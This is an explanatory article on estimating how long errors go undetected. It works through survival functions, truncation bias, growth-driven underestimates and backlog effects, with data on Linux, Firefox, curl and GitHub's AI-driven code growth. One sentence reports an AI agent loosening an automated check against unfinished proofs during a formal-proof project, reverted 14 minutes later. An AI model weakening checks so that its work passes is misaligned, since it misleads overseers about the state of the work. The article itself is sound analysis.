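# Estimating how long errors take to be found when many have not been found yet

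## What is detection latency, and which errors are missing from the records?

Detection latency is the time between making an error, such as a bug in a program, a wrong figure in a report or a gap in a proof, and discovering it. It can range from minutes to decades. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) covers 125,183 bugs from the history of the Linux operating-system kernel. They lasted 2.1 years on average, and the oldest lasted 20.7 years. This average tends to understate how long bugs take to find, because it leaves out those that nobody has found yet, which tend to be the slow ones. Epidemiologists have the same problem with incubation periods, which they can usually measure only after a patient falls ill.

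Detection latency matters in practice for work delegated to AI systems. These systems can produce work faster than anyone can check it, and latency is a natural sign of whether the checking keeps up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists detection delay as a useful measurement for AI agents that work through long tasks, and notes that the capacity of human oversight depends on reviewers' workload and the evidence they have. Reviewers' own impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent, and their confidence stayed flat from task to task while their success at finding defects varied considerably. They ran tests and looked at what the program printed, but did not run the check that could have revealed a silent defect.

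### The dates in an error's life

Detection latency, in the strict sense, is the time from when a person or system makes an error to when someone notices it. People then record the error (in a bug tracker, for example), repair it, and trace it to its origin, which shows when it was made. Published figures often use a different pair of dates, because there is no reliable record of when someone noticed the error.

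Qu's "lifetime", for example, runs from the faulty commit (a recorded change to the code) to the commit that repaired it, so it includes the time between noticing the error and repairing it. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, measures the age of Linux bugs in the same way. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) measures a different interval, from the earliest development artifact connected with a security flaw to the flaw's public disclosure, so its mean of 218.6 days and Qu's 2.1 years are estimates of different quantities.

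Sometimes it hardly matters whether latency is measured to when an error is noticed or to when it is repaired. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, kept a dated log while AI agents wrote a machine-checked mathematical proof. On 20 May 2026 an agent loosened an automated check against unfinished proofs, and another commit restored it 14 minutes later, so the error must have been noticed within those 14 minutes. But when a bug waits a year in a queue of known problems, the time to repair is a poor guide to the time to detection.

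Tracing an error to its origin adds uncertainty. Linux developers are expected to name the faulty commit in a "Fixes:" tag when they repair an error, but Qu found such tags on only about 28% of the commits that mention a fix. For other projects, researchers often use an algorithm called SZZ, which takes the lines that a repair changed and finds when they were last changed before that. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, cite earlier work in which SZZ's output changed for 6% to 13% of bug fixes when researchers switched only the procedure for comparing two versions of a file. All these methods start from a repair, as Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021) stress in *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, so they cannot date an error's origin or measure its latency until somebody repairs it.

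### The survival function and the hazard

Latencies run from minutes to decades, so an average is a crude summary. The survival function and the hazard describe them better. If *T* is the latency of an error, the survival function S(*t*) = P(*T* > *t*) is the probability that the error is still unfound at age *t*. The hazard is the rate at which people find errors of a given age, relative to the number still unfound at that age.

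Suppose a team makes 100 errors on one day, and an observer who knows about all of them watches the team find them.

| Month | Unfound at start | Found during month | Hazard (per month) | Survival function at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 60 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 45 | 9 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 36 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The hazard in each row is the number found divided by the number unfound at the start. An error remains unfound after three months only if it is missed in each month, so S(3) = (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.36. In continuous time, the hazard is the probability density of *T* at age *t* divided by S(*t*).

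Discoveries in the table fall from 40 a month to 6, much more steeply than the hazard, because the count reflects both that fewer errors are left and that those left are harder to find. Most of the fall comes from the smaller number of errors left.

Beale's figures for Linux show how steeply such a rate can fall. He counted how often earlier bug fixes needed a further fix. In 2023, fixes less than 30 days old had 268 follow-ups per 1,000 fix-years (a fix-year is one fix watched for one year). Fixes between one and three years old had 9.2, about a twenty-ninth as many. This is a rate per work item (any unit of finished work that may contain an error), so the denominator includes sound fixes as well as faulty ones. The hazard for the errors themselves must therefore be higher, but we can't tell from the counts by how much.

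### Five errors on one timeline

In most settings, nobody knows about every error. For example, a team makes five errors during a project. At month 3 the team opens a register and from then on records each error when it is discovered. At month 12 an analyst estimates the detection latency. All times are in months from the start of the project.

| Error | Made | Found | True latency | Position at month 12 |
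|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | found before the register opened |
| B | 1 | 8 | 7 | in the register |
| C | 5 | 9 | 4 | in the register |
| D | 2 | 18 | 16 | unfound after 10 months |
| E | 9 | 15 | 6 | unfound after 3 months |

The true mean latency is 7 months, but the analyst cannot know that because D and E have not been found yet. What the analyst can do about D and E depends on a distinction that Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) draw in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*.

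If the analyst knows that D and E exist, their latencies are right-censored. Each error has a row in the data, which shows that D's latency is longer than 10 months and E's is longer than 3. These two spans are their follow-up, the time during which they could have been discovered. If an error enters the data only on discovery, as in the register, the data are right-truncated. D and E then have no rows, and the analyst doesn't know how many errors are missing. *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan* defines truncated data as data for which even the number of omitted cases is unknown.

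Charniga and colleagues illustrate this by drawing one set of disease cases twice, with the same delays each time. A case enters the data at infection in the first drawing and when symptoms appear in the second, so the second drawing omits cases still incubating on the day of analysis.

Error A is missing because the team found it before anyone kept a register, so the data are also left-truncated. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* gives the example of a fleet of power transformers that engineers began to monitor in 1980. Transformers that failed before 1980 are absent from the sample, so all the old ones in it had lasted at least until then.

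The two kinds of truncation bias the mean latency in opposite directions. If the register had existed from the start, it would hold A, B and C, with a mean latency of 4.3 months. Because it started later, it is also missing A, which raises the mean to 5.5 months. This is closer to the true mean of 7 months only by chance.

Qu's data on Linux have both defects. Bugs introduced in 2010 had an average lifetime of 9.9 years, and none were found within a year. Bugs introduced in 2022 had an average lifetime of 0.8 years, and 69% were found within a year. Qu warns that the recent averages will rise as more bugs are found, and so calls the data "right-censored". Under the distinction Charniga and colleagues draw, the data are right-truncated, because they have no rows for bugs from 2022 that are still unfound.

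The rise in the share of bugs found within a year, from 0% for 2010 to 69% for 2022, does not measure how much detection improved, though it may well have improved over those years. Qu regards this share as the fairer comparison and takes its rise for real progress. The 0% comes from the record-keeping. According to Corbet (2022), in *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history*, the tag in its present form, with the identifier of the faulty commit, seems to have first appeared in October 2013. A bug introduced in 2010 and fixed within a year was gone by the end of 2011, too early to carry such a tag. The 69% is a share of the 2022 bugs found so far, and it will fall as bugs that take longer to find are added to the denominator. The left truncation also continues after 2013 because developers adopted the tag gradually. Beale puts the share of commits that carry it at 4% in 2015 and at 15–18% from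 2019.

### A Kaplan–Meier estimate by hand

The Kaplan–Meier method is the standard way to estimate a survival function from right-censored data. Suppose the analyst does know about all five errors, perhaps because an auditor planted them, and has watched each one since the day it was made. The data at month 12, arranged by the errors' age instead of by calendar date, look like this.

| Age in months | What happens | Errors at risk just before | Multiply by | Estimated survival function |
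|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A found | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | watch on E ends | 4 | – | 0.80 |
| 4 | C found | 3 | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| 7 | B found | 2 | 1/2 | 0.27 |
| 10 | watch on D ends | 1 | – | 0.27 |

An error is "at risk" while it is still unfound and under watch. At each discovery, the analyst divides the number found by the number at risk, which gives the hazard at that age, and multiplies the running estimate of the share still unfound by one minus the hazard. E is one of the five errors at risk at age 2, and it leaves the count after age 3 without being counted as found. The estimate falls below one half at 7 months, so the estimated median latency is 7 months. The true median is 6. The estimate is rough because it uses only five errors, and it doesn't extend beyond 10 months because the analyst has watched no error for longer than that.

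The method assumes that the length of an error's follow-up is unrelated to how hard the error is to find. Under this assumption, D and E would have been found at the same rate as other errors of their age if follow-up had continued. The assumption fails if the team's later errors are subtler than its earlier ones, because the later errors have shorter follow-up.

Now suppose the analyst deletes D and E because their latencies are unknown. Three errors remain, the numbers at risk become 3, 2 and 1, and the estimate falls to 0.67, 0.33 and then 0. The median drops to 4 months, and the team appears to find every error within 7 months. Charniga and colleagues note that excluding right-censored cases is equivalent to right-truncating the data and leads to an underestimate of the delay. They give an example from COVID-19 in early 2020, when Overton and colleagues estimated a mean incubation period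 of 3.49 days without adjusting for right truncation and 4.69 days with the adjustment. Based on the unadjusted estimate, a 10-day quarantine would have seemed enough to cover 99% of cases, but the adjusted estimate called for 14 days.

An analyst who has only the register cannot avoid this mistake, because the method needs the number of errors at risk at each age, including errors nobody has found. Statistical software will draw a curve from the latencies of found errors alone, but that curve falls to zero at the longest latency on the list, however many errors remain hidden.

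Left truncation is easier to correct, provided the unfound errors are known. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* explains that the analyst must change the set of cases at risk so that each case counts only from the age at which observation of it began. If the register opened at month 3, error B would join the set at age 2, because the register would not have recorded an earlier discovery of B.

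### What the available data allow

Most sources on real errors are lists of found errors, like Qu's. These lists are easy to assemble, since each repair comes with a date and often a pointer to its origin, but they are right-truncated. A common precaution is to drop the most recent material. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) leaves out the last ten kernel releases because their history is short. This removes the work with the least follow-up, but the list still lacks errors in older releases that have not yet been found.

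Another approach is to follow every work item, whether or not anyone has found an error in it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from the day each entered its project until a later commit changed or deleted it. Lines still unmodified on 31 December 2025 are right-censored. The data include every line, so the number at risk is known at every age and the standard Kaplan–Meier estimator applies. However, the study measures time to modification, which need not involve an error.

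A team could use the same design with "first error found" as the event, but the result would still not be the survival function of errors, because most work items may contain no error. Suppose people have found errors in 5% of items after a year. The curve to date can be the same whether 5% of items were faulty and reviewers have caught them all, or 10% were faulty and half of the errors are still there.

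The analyst also cannot set the sound items aside, because nobody knows which they are. Falessi and colleagues describe a file in the Apache project BookKeeper that appears free of defects in releases seven and eight to anyone who labels the data just after release eight. Anyone who labels the same two releases after release eleven would call the file defective, because a dormant defect has been found by then. When they removed the files labelled clean in the latest release from their data, models that predict which files are defective improved, and recall (the share of truly defective files that a model catches) rose by about 30%.

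The difficulty disappears if one can start with a cohort of errors all known to exist, which gives ordinary survival data, like the five errors with the auditor. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) comes close. Its researchers ran static analysis, an automated inspection that does not execute the program, on commits written by AI tools. They listed the issues each commit introduced and checked whether each was still present in the latest version of the code. This list includes issues that no developer has discovered. But the researchers observed removal rather than discovery, and a developer can remove an issue by rewriting the file without noticing it. The list also includes only issues that a static analyser can recognise, which are presumably among the easier ones to find. Planting errors lets a team measure time to discovery directly, but the result applies to the team's own errors only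 to the extent that the planted ones are equally hard to find.

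## How far does the average latency of found errors understate the truth when work is growing?

A list of found errors leaves out the slow ones, and it leaves out more of them when the volume of work is growing. Suppose a team's output doubles every 6 months and its errors increase in step. An error found today after a year dates from a time when the team made a quarter as many errors a month as it does now, and one found after two years dates from a time when it made a sixteenth as many. Errors found within weeks come from the team's busiest period, so they make up a large part of today's discoveries and make the average latency look short.

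Park, Akhmetzhanov and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating epidemiological delay distributions for infectious diseases*, compare this effect to one in demography. A growing population has more young people than its death rates alone would produce, and a shrinking one has more old people. The average age in a fast-growing country is therefore a poor guide to how long its people live.

### Forward and backward views of a delay

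An analyst can group errors by when they were made or by when they were found. The forward distribution of latency comes from taking all the errors made in one month and following each until it is found. The backward distribution comes from taking all the errors found in one month and tracing each back to when it was made. An error has the same latency either way, but the two groups contain different errors.

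Park and colleagues illustrate the difference with the delay from first symptoms to a positive test in a simulated epidemic that grows exponentially. People who fell ill on day 25 had delays that matched the distribution used in the simulation. People who tested positive on day 25 had shorter delays on average, because recent patients outnumbered earlier ones.

The forward distribution shows how long an error made today is likely to stay hidden, but it is incomplete for recent months because many of their errors have not been found yet. A team that reports the average age of the bugs it found this month is using the backward distribution, which is available immediately. Even if that average includes every bug found that month, it can be far from the forward mean.

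### Deriving the bias

Suppose a team makes errors at a rate proportional to exp(*rt*), where *t* is time in months and *r* is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln(2)/*r* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2020, *Challenges in control of Covid-19*), so if errors double every 6 months, *r* is about 0.116 per month. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability density of latency *x* in the forward view, and assume it is the same for errors from every month.

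Now take the errors that the team finds at time *s* with latency *x*. The team made them at time *s* − *x*, when its error rate was proportional to exp(*r*(*s* − *x*)), and *f*(*x*) gives the proportion of errors that take that long to find. The number of such discoveries is therefore proportional to

exp(*r*(*s* − *x*)) × *f*(*x*) = exp(*rs*) × exp(−*rx*) × *f*(*x*).

The factor exp(*rs*) is the same for every latency, so it cancels when the analyst divides by the total to get a density:

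*b*(*x*) = exp(−*rx*) *f*(*x*) / ∫ exp(−*ry*) *f*(*y*) d*y*.

This is the backward density that Park and colleagues derive for exponential growth. It weights the true frequency of each latency of *x* months by the volume of work *x* months ago relative to today's.

The date *s* no longer appears in the result, so each month's discoveries have the same distribution of latencies, and so does the complete list of errors found to date. For such a list, the bias from growth and the bias from right truncation are the same bias. Park and colleagues note that some epidemiologists have missed this and tried to correct for both, adjusting for one bias twice.

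The denominator is also the share of all errors made so far that the team has found. An error made *a* months ago is in the list if its latency is at most *a*, and averaging the probability of this over a growing stock of errors gives this integral.

### Worked numbers for a constant hazard

The arithmetic is simplest when the hazard is constant, so that an old unfound error is as likely to turn up this month as a new one. If the mean latency is *m*, the hazard is 1/*m* and *f*(*x*) = (1/*m*) exp(−*x*/*m*). Multiplying by exp(−*rx*) gives another exponential curve, which falls at the rate *r* + 1/*m* instead of 1/*m*. It follows that

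observed mean = 1/(*r* + 1/*m*) = *m*/(1 + *rm*)

share found = 1/(1 + *rm*).

The observed mean depends on the sum of the hazard and the growth rate. If the true mean is 12 months, the hazard is 0.083 per month, and growth that doubles output every 6 months adds 0.116. The average latency of found errors then depends more on how fast the team's output is growing than on how fast the team finds errors.

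| True mean latency (months) | Observed mean, volume doubling every 6 months | Share found | Observed mean, volume doubling every 4 months | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 | 59% | 2.9 | 49% |
| 12 | 5.0 | 42% | 3.9 | 32% |
| 24 | 6.4 | 27% | 4.7 | 19% |
| 48 | 7.3 | 15% | 5.2 | 11% |

If work doubles every 6 months, a team with a true mean of 12 months will observe a mean of 5.0 months and will have found 42% of the errors it has made. If the true mean is 24 months, the observed mean rises only to 6.4 months, and the share found drops to 27%. The observed mean cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 8.7 months here, however long the true mean is.

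This flatness makes it hard to infer the true mean from the observed one. Observed means of 6.4 and 7.3 months, less than a month apart, correspond to true means of 24 and 48 months.

The observed mean can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose the true mean doubles from 12 to 24 months while the doubling time of the work falls from 6 months to 4. The observed mean drops from 5.0 to 4.7 months, so detection seems slightly faster when it is half as fast. At the new growth rate, the true mean would have to reach 39 months to bring the observed mean back to 5.0. Delegating work to AI systems could plausibly produce this combination, since a surge in output shortens the doubling time and also gives reviewers more to check.

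### How the spread of latencies changes the result

The rate of follow-up fixes in Beale's Linux data fell steeply with age, so the convenient assumption of a constant hazard does not fit. When the hazard falls like this, latencies have a long tail, with many errors found quickly and a minority lasting for years.

The bias depends on how much latencies vary. If growth is slow, the observed mean is lower than the true mean by roughly *r* times the variance of latency. If every error has the same latency, no short latencies are over-represented and the observed mean is correct. The table below compares three latency patterns, each with a true mean of 12 months and work that doubles every 6 months.

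| Pattern of latency | Observed mean (months) | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| An audit finds every error after exactly 12 months | 12.0 | 25% |
| Constant hazard | 5.0 | 42% |
| 80% of errors have a mean of 3 months, 20% a mean of 48 | 2.5 | 62% |

The ceiling of 1/*r* does not always hold. In the audit example, 12 months exceeds the ceiling of 8.7. The ceiling does hold when shorter latencies are always more common than longer ones, as with a constant or falling hazard.

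In the long-tailed pattern, the observed mean latency is about a fifth of the true mean, even though the team has found more of its errors than in the other two cases. Slow errors account for 20% of the errors made, 5% of those found, and 45% of those not yet found.

The observed mean in this pattern can fall even when growth does not change. If the slow errors become harder to find and their mean latency doubles from 48 to 96 months, the true mean for all errors rises from 12 to 21.6 months, but the observed mean falls from 2.5 to 2.4. The slow errors that are found have slightly longer latencies than before, but fewer of them are found, so the quick errors count for more in the average.

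Incubation periods vary less, relative to their mean, than a constant hazard would imply, so their bias is smaller. Pellis and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 had a mean incubation period of 4.84 days, with a standard deviation of 2.79 days. They corrected for truncation and assumed that infections were growing at 0.25 per day, doubling about every 2.8 days. Applying the formula for *b*(*x*) to their fitted curve gives a mean of 3.5 days among people who already have symptoms, compared with 2.2 days under the constant-hazard formula.

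The formula's result of 3.5 days almost matches Overton and colleagues' unadjusted estimate for early 2020. Overton also co-wrote *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, so the two estimates may share data, and their agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates would be.

### Steady and shrinking volume

Even a team with steady output gets a biased average if its record is short. Suppose the team began work 24 months ago. An error that takes 2 months to find is in the list if the team made it in the first 22 months, while one that takes 20 months is in the list only if the team made it in the first 4. In general, for a record of length *L*, the number of listed errors with latency *x* is proportional to the true frequency of *x* times *L* − *x*, and latencies longer than *L* are missing.

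With a constant hazard and a true mean latency of 12 months, the mean latency of all errors found so far is 3.4 months after one year of steady work, 5.7 after two years, 9.1 after five and 10.7 after ten. The bias therefore shrinks with time when work is steady. Waiting does not remove it under exponential growth, because new work always outweighs the old. Volume that doubles every 6 months distorts the average about as much as a 20-month record of steady work does, but the distortion lasts as long as the growth does.

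The errors found in the latest month have the same mean latency as the complete list of found errors under exponential growth, but not under steady volume. After two years of steady volume, the mean is 8.2 months for the latest month's errors and 5.7 months for the complete list. Every month since the team began had the same volume of work, so the latest month's errors lack only the latencies longer than two years. The complete list also includes errors found in the early months, when no error could be old.

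When volume shrinks, the bias in recently found errors reverses. The growth rate *r* is negative, so exp(−*rx*) gives extra weight to long latencies. Park and colleagues explain that in a declining epidemic, people who fell ill long ago make up a relatively large share of those who test positive on a given day. For a team whose output halves every 24 months, a true mean of 12 months appears as 18.4 among the errors found this month. If output halved in less than about 8 months, the observed mean would keep rising without levelling off, as old errors made up more and more of the discoveries.

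When work is declining, right truncation has little effect on the complete list of found errors, because few errors are recent enough to be still undiscovered. The list's mean latency therefore approaches the true value, and it is a better estimate than the mean for the latest month.

These opposite biases matter when a team compares a growing kind of work with one it is phasing out. Suppose AI-written work doubles every 6 months, human-written work halves every 24 months, and errors in both have a true mean latency of 12 months. Among errors found this month, the average latency is 5.0 months for AI-written work and 18.4 months for human-written work.

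### How fast is AI-written work growing?

The size of the bias depends on the growth rate, which is hard to estimate for AI-written code. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of AI tools. In projects with at least one commit attributed to AI, such commits rose from 1.6% of activity in December 2025 to 6.7% by March 2026, excluding bots.

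If total activity in these projects had been constant, this would mean a doubling time of about a month and a half. But the figures are shares, which can rise because people commit less as well as because AI tools commit more. The choice of projects also exaggerates the rise, because a project that first used an AI tool in March is counted for the whole period, so its human commits lower the share for December.

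The same census also reports monthly volumes, which show a different pattern from the shares. AI-attributed commits rose from 75,000 in December 2024 to 320,000 by mid-2025, which implies doubling about every three months. Yet the peak between December 2025 and March 2026 was also a little over 320,000. Khosravani and Mockus caution that each snapshot covers more repositories than the last and that the newest commits are incomplete. Their methods also miss AI use that leaves no trace. The volumes may therefore be no better than the shares as a guide to growth.

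*GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) gives more recent counts from the code-hosting platform's records. Pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) that began with an AI agent's draft numbered 110 million in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, so the volume doubled every 2.3 months. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. The shares alone would suggest a doubling time of nearly five months, because the total number of pull requests was also growing.

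Other measures on the same platform grew more slowly. Merged pull requests, the closest measure to finished work items, rose from 402 million a year to 1.3 billion in two years, according to Rojas. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives 7.38 billion commits for September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) reported a still faster pace in August. These three measures include both human and AI work.

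The table gives the constant-hazard formula's result for each growth rate, assuming that the rate has held for a long time and that errors grow in proportion to volume.

| Measure of volume on GitHub | Growth | Doubling time (months) | Highest possible observed mean | Observed mean if the true mean is 12 | Observed mean if the true mean is 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 3.2-fold in 24 months | 14 | 20.4 | 7.6 | 11.0 |
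| All commits, year to September 2026 | 5-fold in 12 months | 5.2 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| All commits, to August 2026 | 2-fold in 4 months | 4.0 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Pull requests begun by AI agents | 6-fold in 6 months | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

If work grew as fast as merged pull requests, the average latency of found errors would still rise when errors took longer to find, though it would understate the increase. It would hardly rise if work grew as fast as agent-drafted pull requests, since doubling the true mean from 12 to 24 months would then add about ten days to the observed mean.

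The assumption that errors grow at the same rate as pull requests is uncertain because, as EconoTimes points out, GitHub's counts do not measure the quality of the work. If AI tools make fewer errors per change than they did six months ago, errors are growing more slowly than pull requests and the bias is smaller.

The growth is also too recent for the formula to apply in full. According to EconoTimes, GitHub dates the increase in activity to around June 2026. Suppose volume had been steady for years and then rose sixfold in six months, with a constant hazard and a true mean latency of 12 months throughout. The average latency of errors found in a given month would be 12 months before the rise and 7.4 months at the end of it. If the growth continued, the average would keep falling towards 2.6 months. A team tracking this average would see detection appear to get faster each month, even though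 it was finding errors no faster than before.

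## Why can the recorded age of errors rise when detection improves?

A better way of finding errors can make detection look slower for a while. When a team adopts a new scanning tool or hires an auditor, the tool or auditor checks everything the team has already produced as well as new work, and finds errors that earlier methods had missed for years. The average age of the errors found that month jumps, even though new errors will now be found sooner.

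In the examples so far, an error's hazard depended only on its age and on how hard it was to find. A new detector changes the hazard for errors of every age on the same calendar date. Insurers have the same problem when a claims office starts processing claims faster or slower.

### What a new tool does to a backlog

Suppose a team has made ten errors a month for a very long time. Each month, nine are easy to find, with a mean latency of 1 month, and one is hard, with a mean latency of 100 months. Each kind has a constant hazard, 1 per month for the easy errors and 0.01 per month for the hard ones.

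The number of unfound errors settles at the level where the team finds errors as fast as new ones arrive. One hard error arrives each month and the team finds 1% of the unfound hard errors each month, so 100 hard errors are unfound. Nine easy errors arrive each month and the team finds all the unfound easy errors each month, so 9 easy errors are unfound. The ten errors found each month have a mean age of (9 × 1 + 1 × 100) / 10 = 10.9 months. This is also the true mean latency, because the volume is steady and the record is long.

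Then a new tool makes hard errors ten times easier to find, which raises their hazard to 0.1 per month. At first, the team finds 100 × 0.1 = 10 of them a month. These come from the backlog and are 100 months old on average, so the mean age of all errors found is now (9 × 1 + 10 × 100) / 19 = 53.1 months. A hard error made after the tool arrives lasts only 10 months on average, so the true mean latency of new errors has dropped to (9 × 1 + 1 × 10) / 10 = 1.9 months.

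| Time | Errors found per month | Hard errors among them | Mean age at discovery (months) | True mean latency of new errors (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| On arrival | 19.0 | 10.0 | 53.1 | 1.9 |
| After 1 year | 12.7 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| After 2 years | 10.8 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| After 3 years | 10.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| After 5 years | 10.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

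After *t* months, 100 × exp(−0.1*t*) of the original hard errors are still unfound, and their average age is 100 + *t* months, so the backlog gets older as it shrinks. The mean age at discovery stays above its old level for 25 months. A manager who watched only this average would conclude that the tool had made detection five times slower.

By the same arithmetic, the recorded age can fall when detection gets worse. Suppose the team stops a regular audit instead, and the hazard of hard errors drops from 0.01 to 0.001 per month. The team now finds a hard error only once every ten months. The mean age at discovery falls at once from 10.9 to 2.1 months, while the true mean latency of new errors rises to 100.9 months.

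Grouping errors by the month in which the team made them avoids the jump, but it blurs the date of the improvement. If the team had found every error, those made ten years before the tool arrived would have a mean latency of 8.2 months, those made five years before 6.0 months, those made one year before 2.9 months, and those made afterwards 1.9 months. The tool shortens the latency of every old error it finds, so a single abrupt improvement can look like a gradual one that began years before the tool existed.

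### The AI-assisted searches of 2026

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month through 2025. Simon Willison takes these figures from Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, which describes searching the browser's code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and other AI models. According to LWN's *Firefox* (2026), Firefox 150 alone contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could exploit) found by Claude Mythos Preview.

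Mozilla describes some of the bugs in detail, including a 20-year-old bug affecting XSLT, a language for transforming documents, and a 15-year-old bug in the code for a web-form element. Mozilla presumably chose striking cases, so these ages are a poor guide to the average.

The count is better evidence that the searches cleared a backlog. It rose about seventeenfold, which new code could explain only if Firefox's developers had suddenly begun to make seventeen times as many errors. heise's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April as in the previous two years* also credits the rise mainly to Mythos. Mozilla names two causes, more capable models and better techniques for steering them, so the new detector was the combination of both.

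Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over networks, traces each of its vulnerabilities back to the commit that introduced it. The oldest was reported on 13 May 2026 and affects versions 7.7 to 8.20.0, according to the project's advisory, *CVE-2026-8932* (2026). The security company AISLE, which found the flaw, dates version 7.7 to 22 March 2001, so the flaw was just over 25 years old when it was reported. The previous record, which Stenberg announced under his handle bagder, was 24.97 years.

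The recorded ages of errors are bound to rise as a project gets older. Stenberg's *keep finding old security problems* (2017) examined the ages of curl's flaws and found that the oldest had lasted 17 years, when the project was 19 years old.

The number of vulnerabilities found also rose. curl's *Project status dashboard* lists nine vulnerabilities published in 2025 and 170 in total by the end of that year. The total reached 215 with the early September 2026 release, and Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, announced another 22 for October.

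#### Why the average age at curl has not fallen

In *Approaching zero bugs* (April 2026), Stenberg proposed using the age of newly found bugs to measure progress. He argued that if the tools can find almost everything, soon only recently added bugs will be left to find, and the ages should fall sharply. He saw no fall in the average or median age and concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs.

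The argument is right about where the ages should end up, but in the worked example the average jumps to 53 months before it approaches 1.9. If the ages have not fallen, the tool may therefore be finding nothing new, or it may be emptying a large backlog. The number of finds helps to distinguish these cases, since it would stay flat in the first and rise in the second. At curl it rose. Stenberg's conclusion still stands, because a backlog that yields 25-year-old flaws is not nearly empty.

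His graph also changes slowly, because it averages the ages of all the vulnerabilities found since the project began. According to the dashboard's figures, the mean age was 7.85 years in January 2026, when the list had 176 entries. In May, when it had 188, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 8, 2026* gave the mean as eight years. The average age of the 12 vulnerabilities added in between could have been anywhere from 2 to 18 years, and the mean would still have rounded to eight.

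The median is less stable. *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (Stenberg, 2024) gives it as 7.1 years in December 2024. It was 5.9 years in the dashboard's January 2026 data and about seven years again in May. An average over recent finds would respond sooner but rest on few cases. The last five entries in the January data have a mean age of 9.9 years, two years above the mean for the full list, but five flaws are too few to establish a jump.

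We might also expect a smaller jump at curl than in the worked example, because curl's finds were already old. The team in the example had been finding mostly young errors, so a surge of old ones raised the average sharply. In 2017 Stenberg divided the age of each curl flaw by the age of the project when the flaw was reported. The median was 49%, and 27% of the flaws had been present for at least 80% of the project's life. Random draws from a backlog spread evenly over the project's history would have given 50% and 20%. A better tool working on such a backlog would find many more flaws, but the average age of the finds would hardly change.

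#### What else moves the number of finds

How many bugs a detector finds depends on what earlier detectors have left behind. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, by Stenberg, reports that a scan of curl with Mythos in May 2026 found one confirmed vulnerability and about twenty other bugs. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg attributed the difference partly to the earlier tools having more and easier bugs to find. The 25-year-old flaw turned up within days of his post, so the small number of finds did not mean that little was left.

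The number of errors found also depends on how much attention the code gets. By AISLE's account, that post set off a wave of research on curl, and the next release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities. The maintainers took a break and accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and the release that followed fixed nine. The drop from 18 to 9 did not mean that the backlog was running out, since the 22 announced for October came next.

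### Two decades of Linux fixes

The surge in searching for errors in Firefox and curl is easy to date. Qu's data on the Linux kernel cover twenty years in which many tools arrived, so their effects are harder to separate.

Qu began with about ten thousand of the most recent fixes, all made in 2025. The bugs they repaired had lasted 2.8 years on average, compared with 2.1 years for all 125,183 fixes since 2005. In the 2025 sample, 19.4% of bugs had lasted at least five years, compared with 13.5% in the full history. But bugs introduced in later years seem to have progressively shorter lifetimes. Qu concludes that developers are catching new bugs faster while slowly working through a backlog of old ones.

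The worked example shows that both can be true at once. But the average for 2025 could be higher even without a better detector. Linux's present version history begins on 16 April 2005, so the longest lifetime that could be recorded was 9.7 years for a fix made at the end of 2014 and 20.7 years for one made at the end of 2025. Because the record gets longer every year, recently found errors will be older on average than those in the complete list, even if detection never changes. The same thing happened to the team with two years of steady output.

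The oldest bug in the data has a recorded lifetime of 20.7 years, which is the full length of the version history, so the bug may be older.

Qu also found that networking bugs fixed in 2025 had lasted 5.2 years on average, compared with 2.9 years in the kernel's full history, while graphics driver bugs averaged 1.4 years in both. Qu attributes the difference to a backlog of very old networking bugs. A lengthening record would produce the same difference, because few graphics bugs last long enough to be affected by it.

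Better evidence would be a surge in discoveries of old bugs soon after a dated event. One candidate is the 2015 release of syzkaller, a tool that tests the kernel with automatically generated inputs. Qu lists it among the likely causes of faster detection. Qu puts the backlog at about 5,400 bugs that had gone undetected for more than five years, but every bug in the data has been fixed, so this figure covers only the part that developers have already cleared.

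### Where the records begin and end

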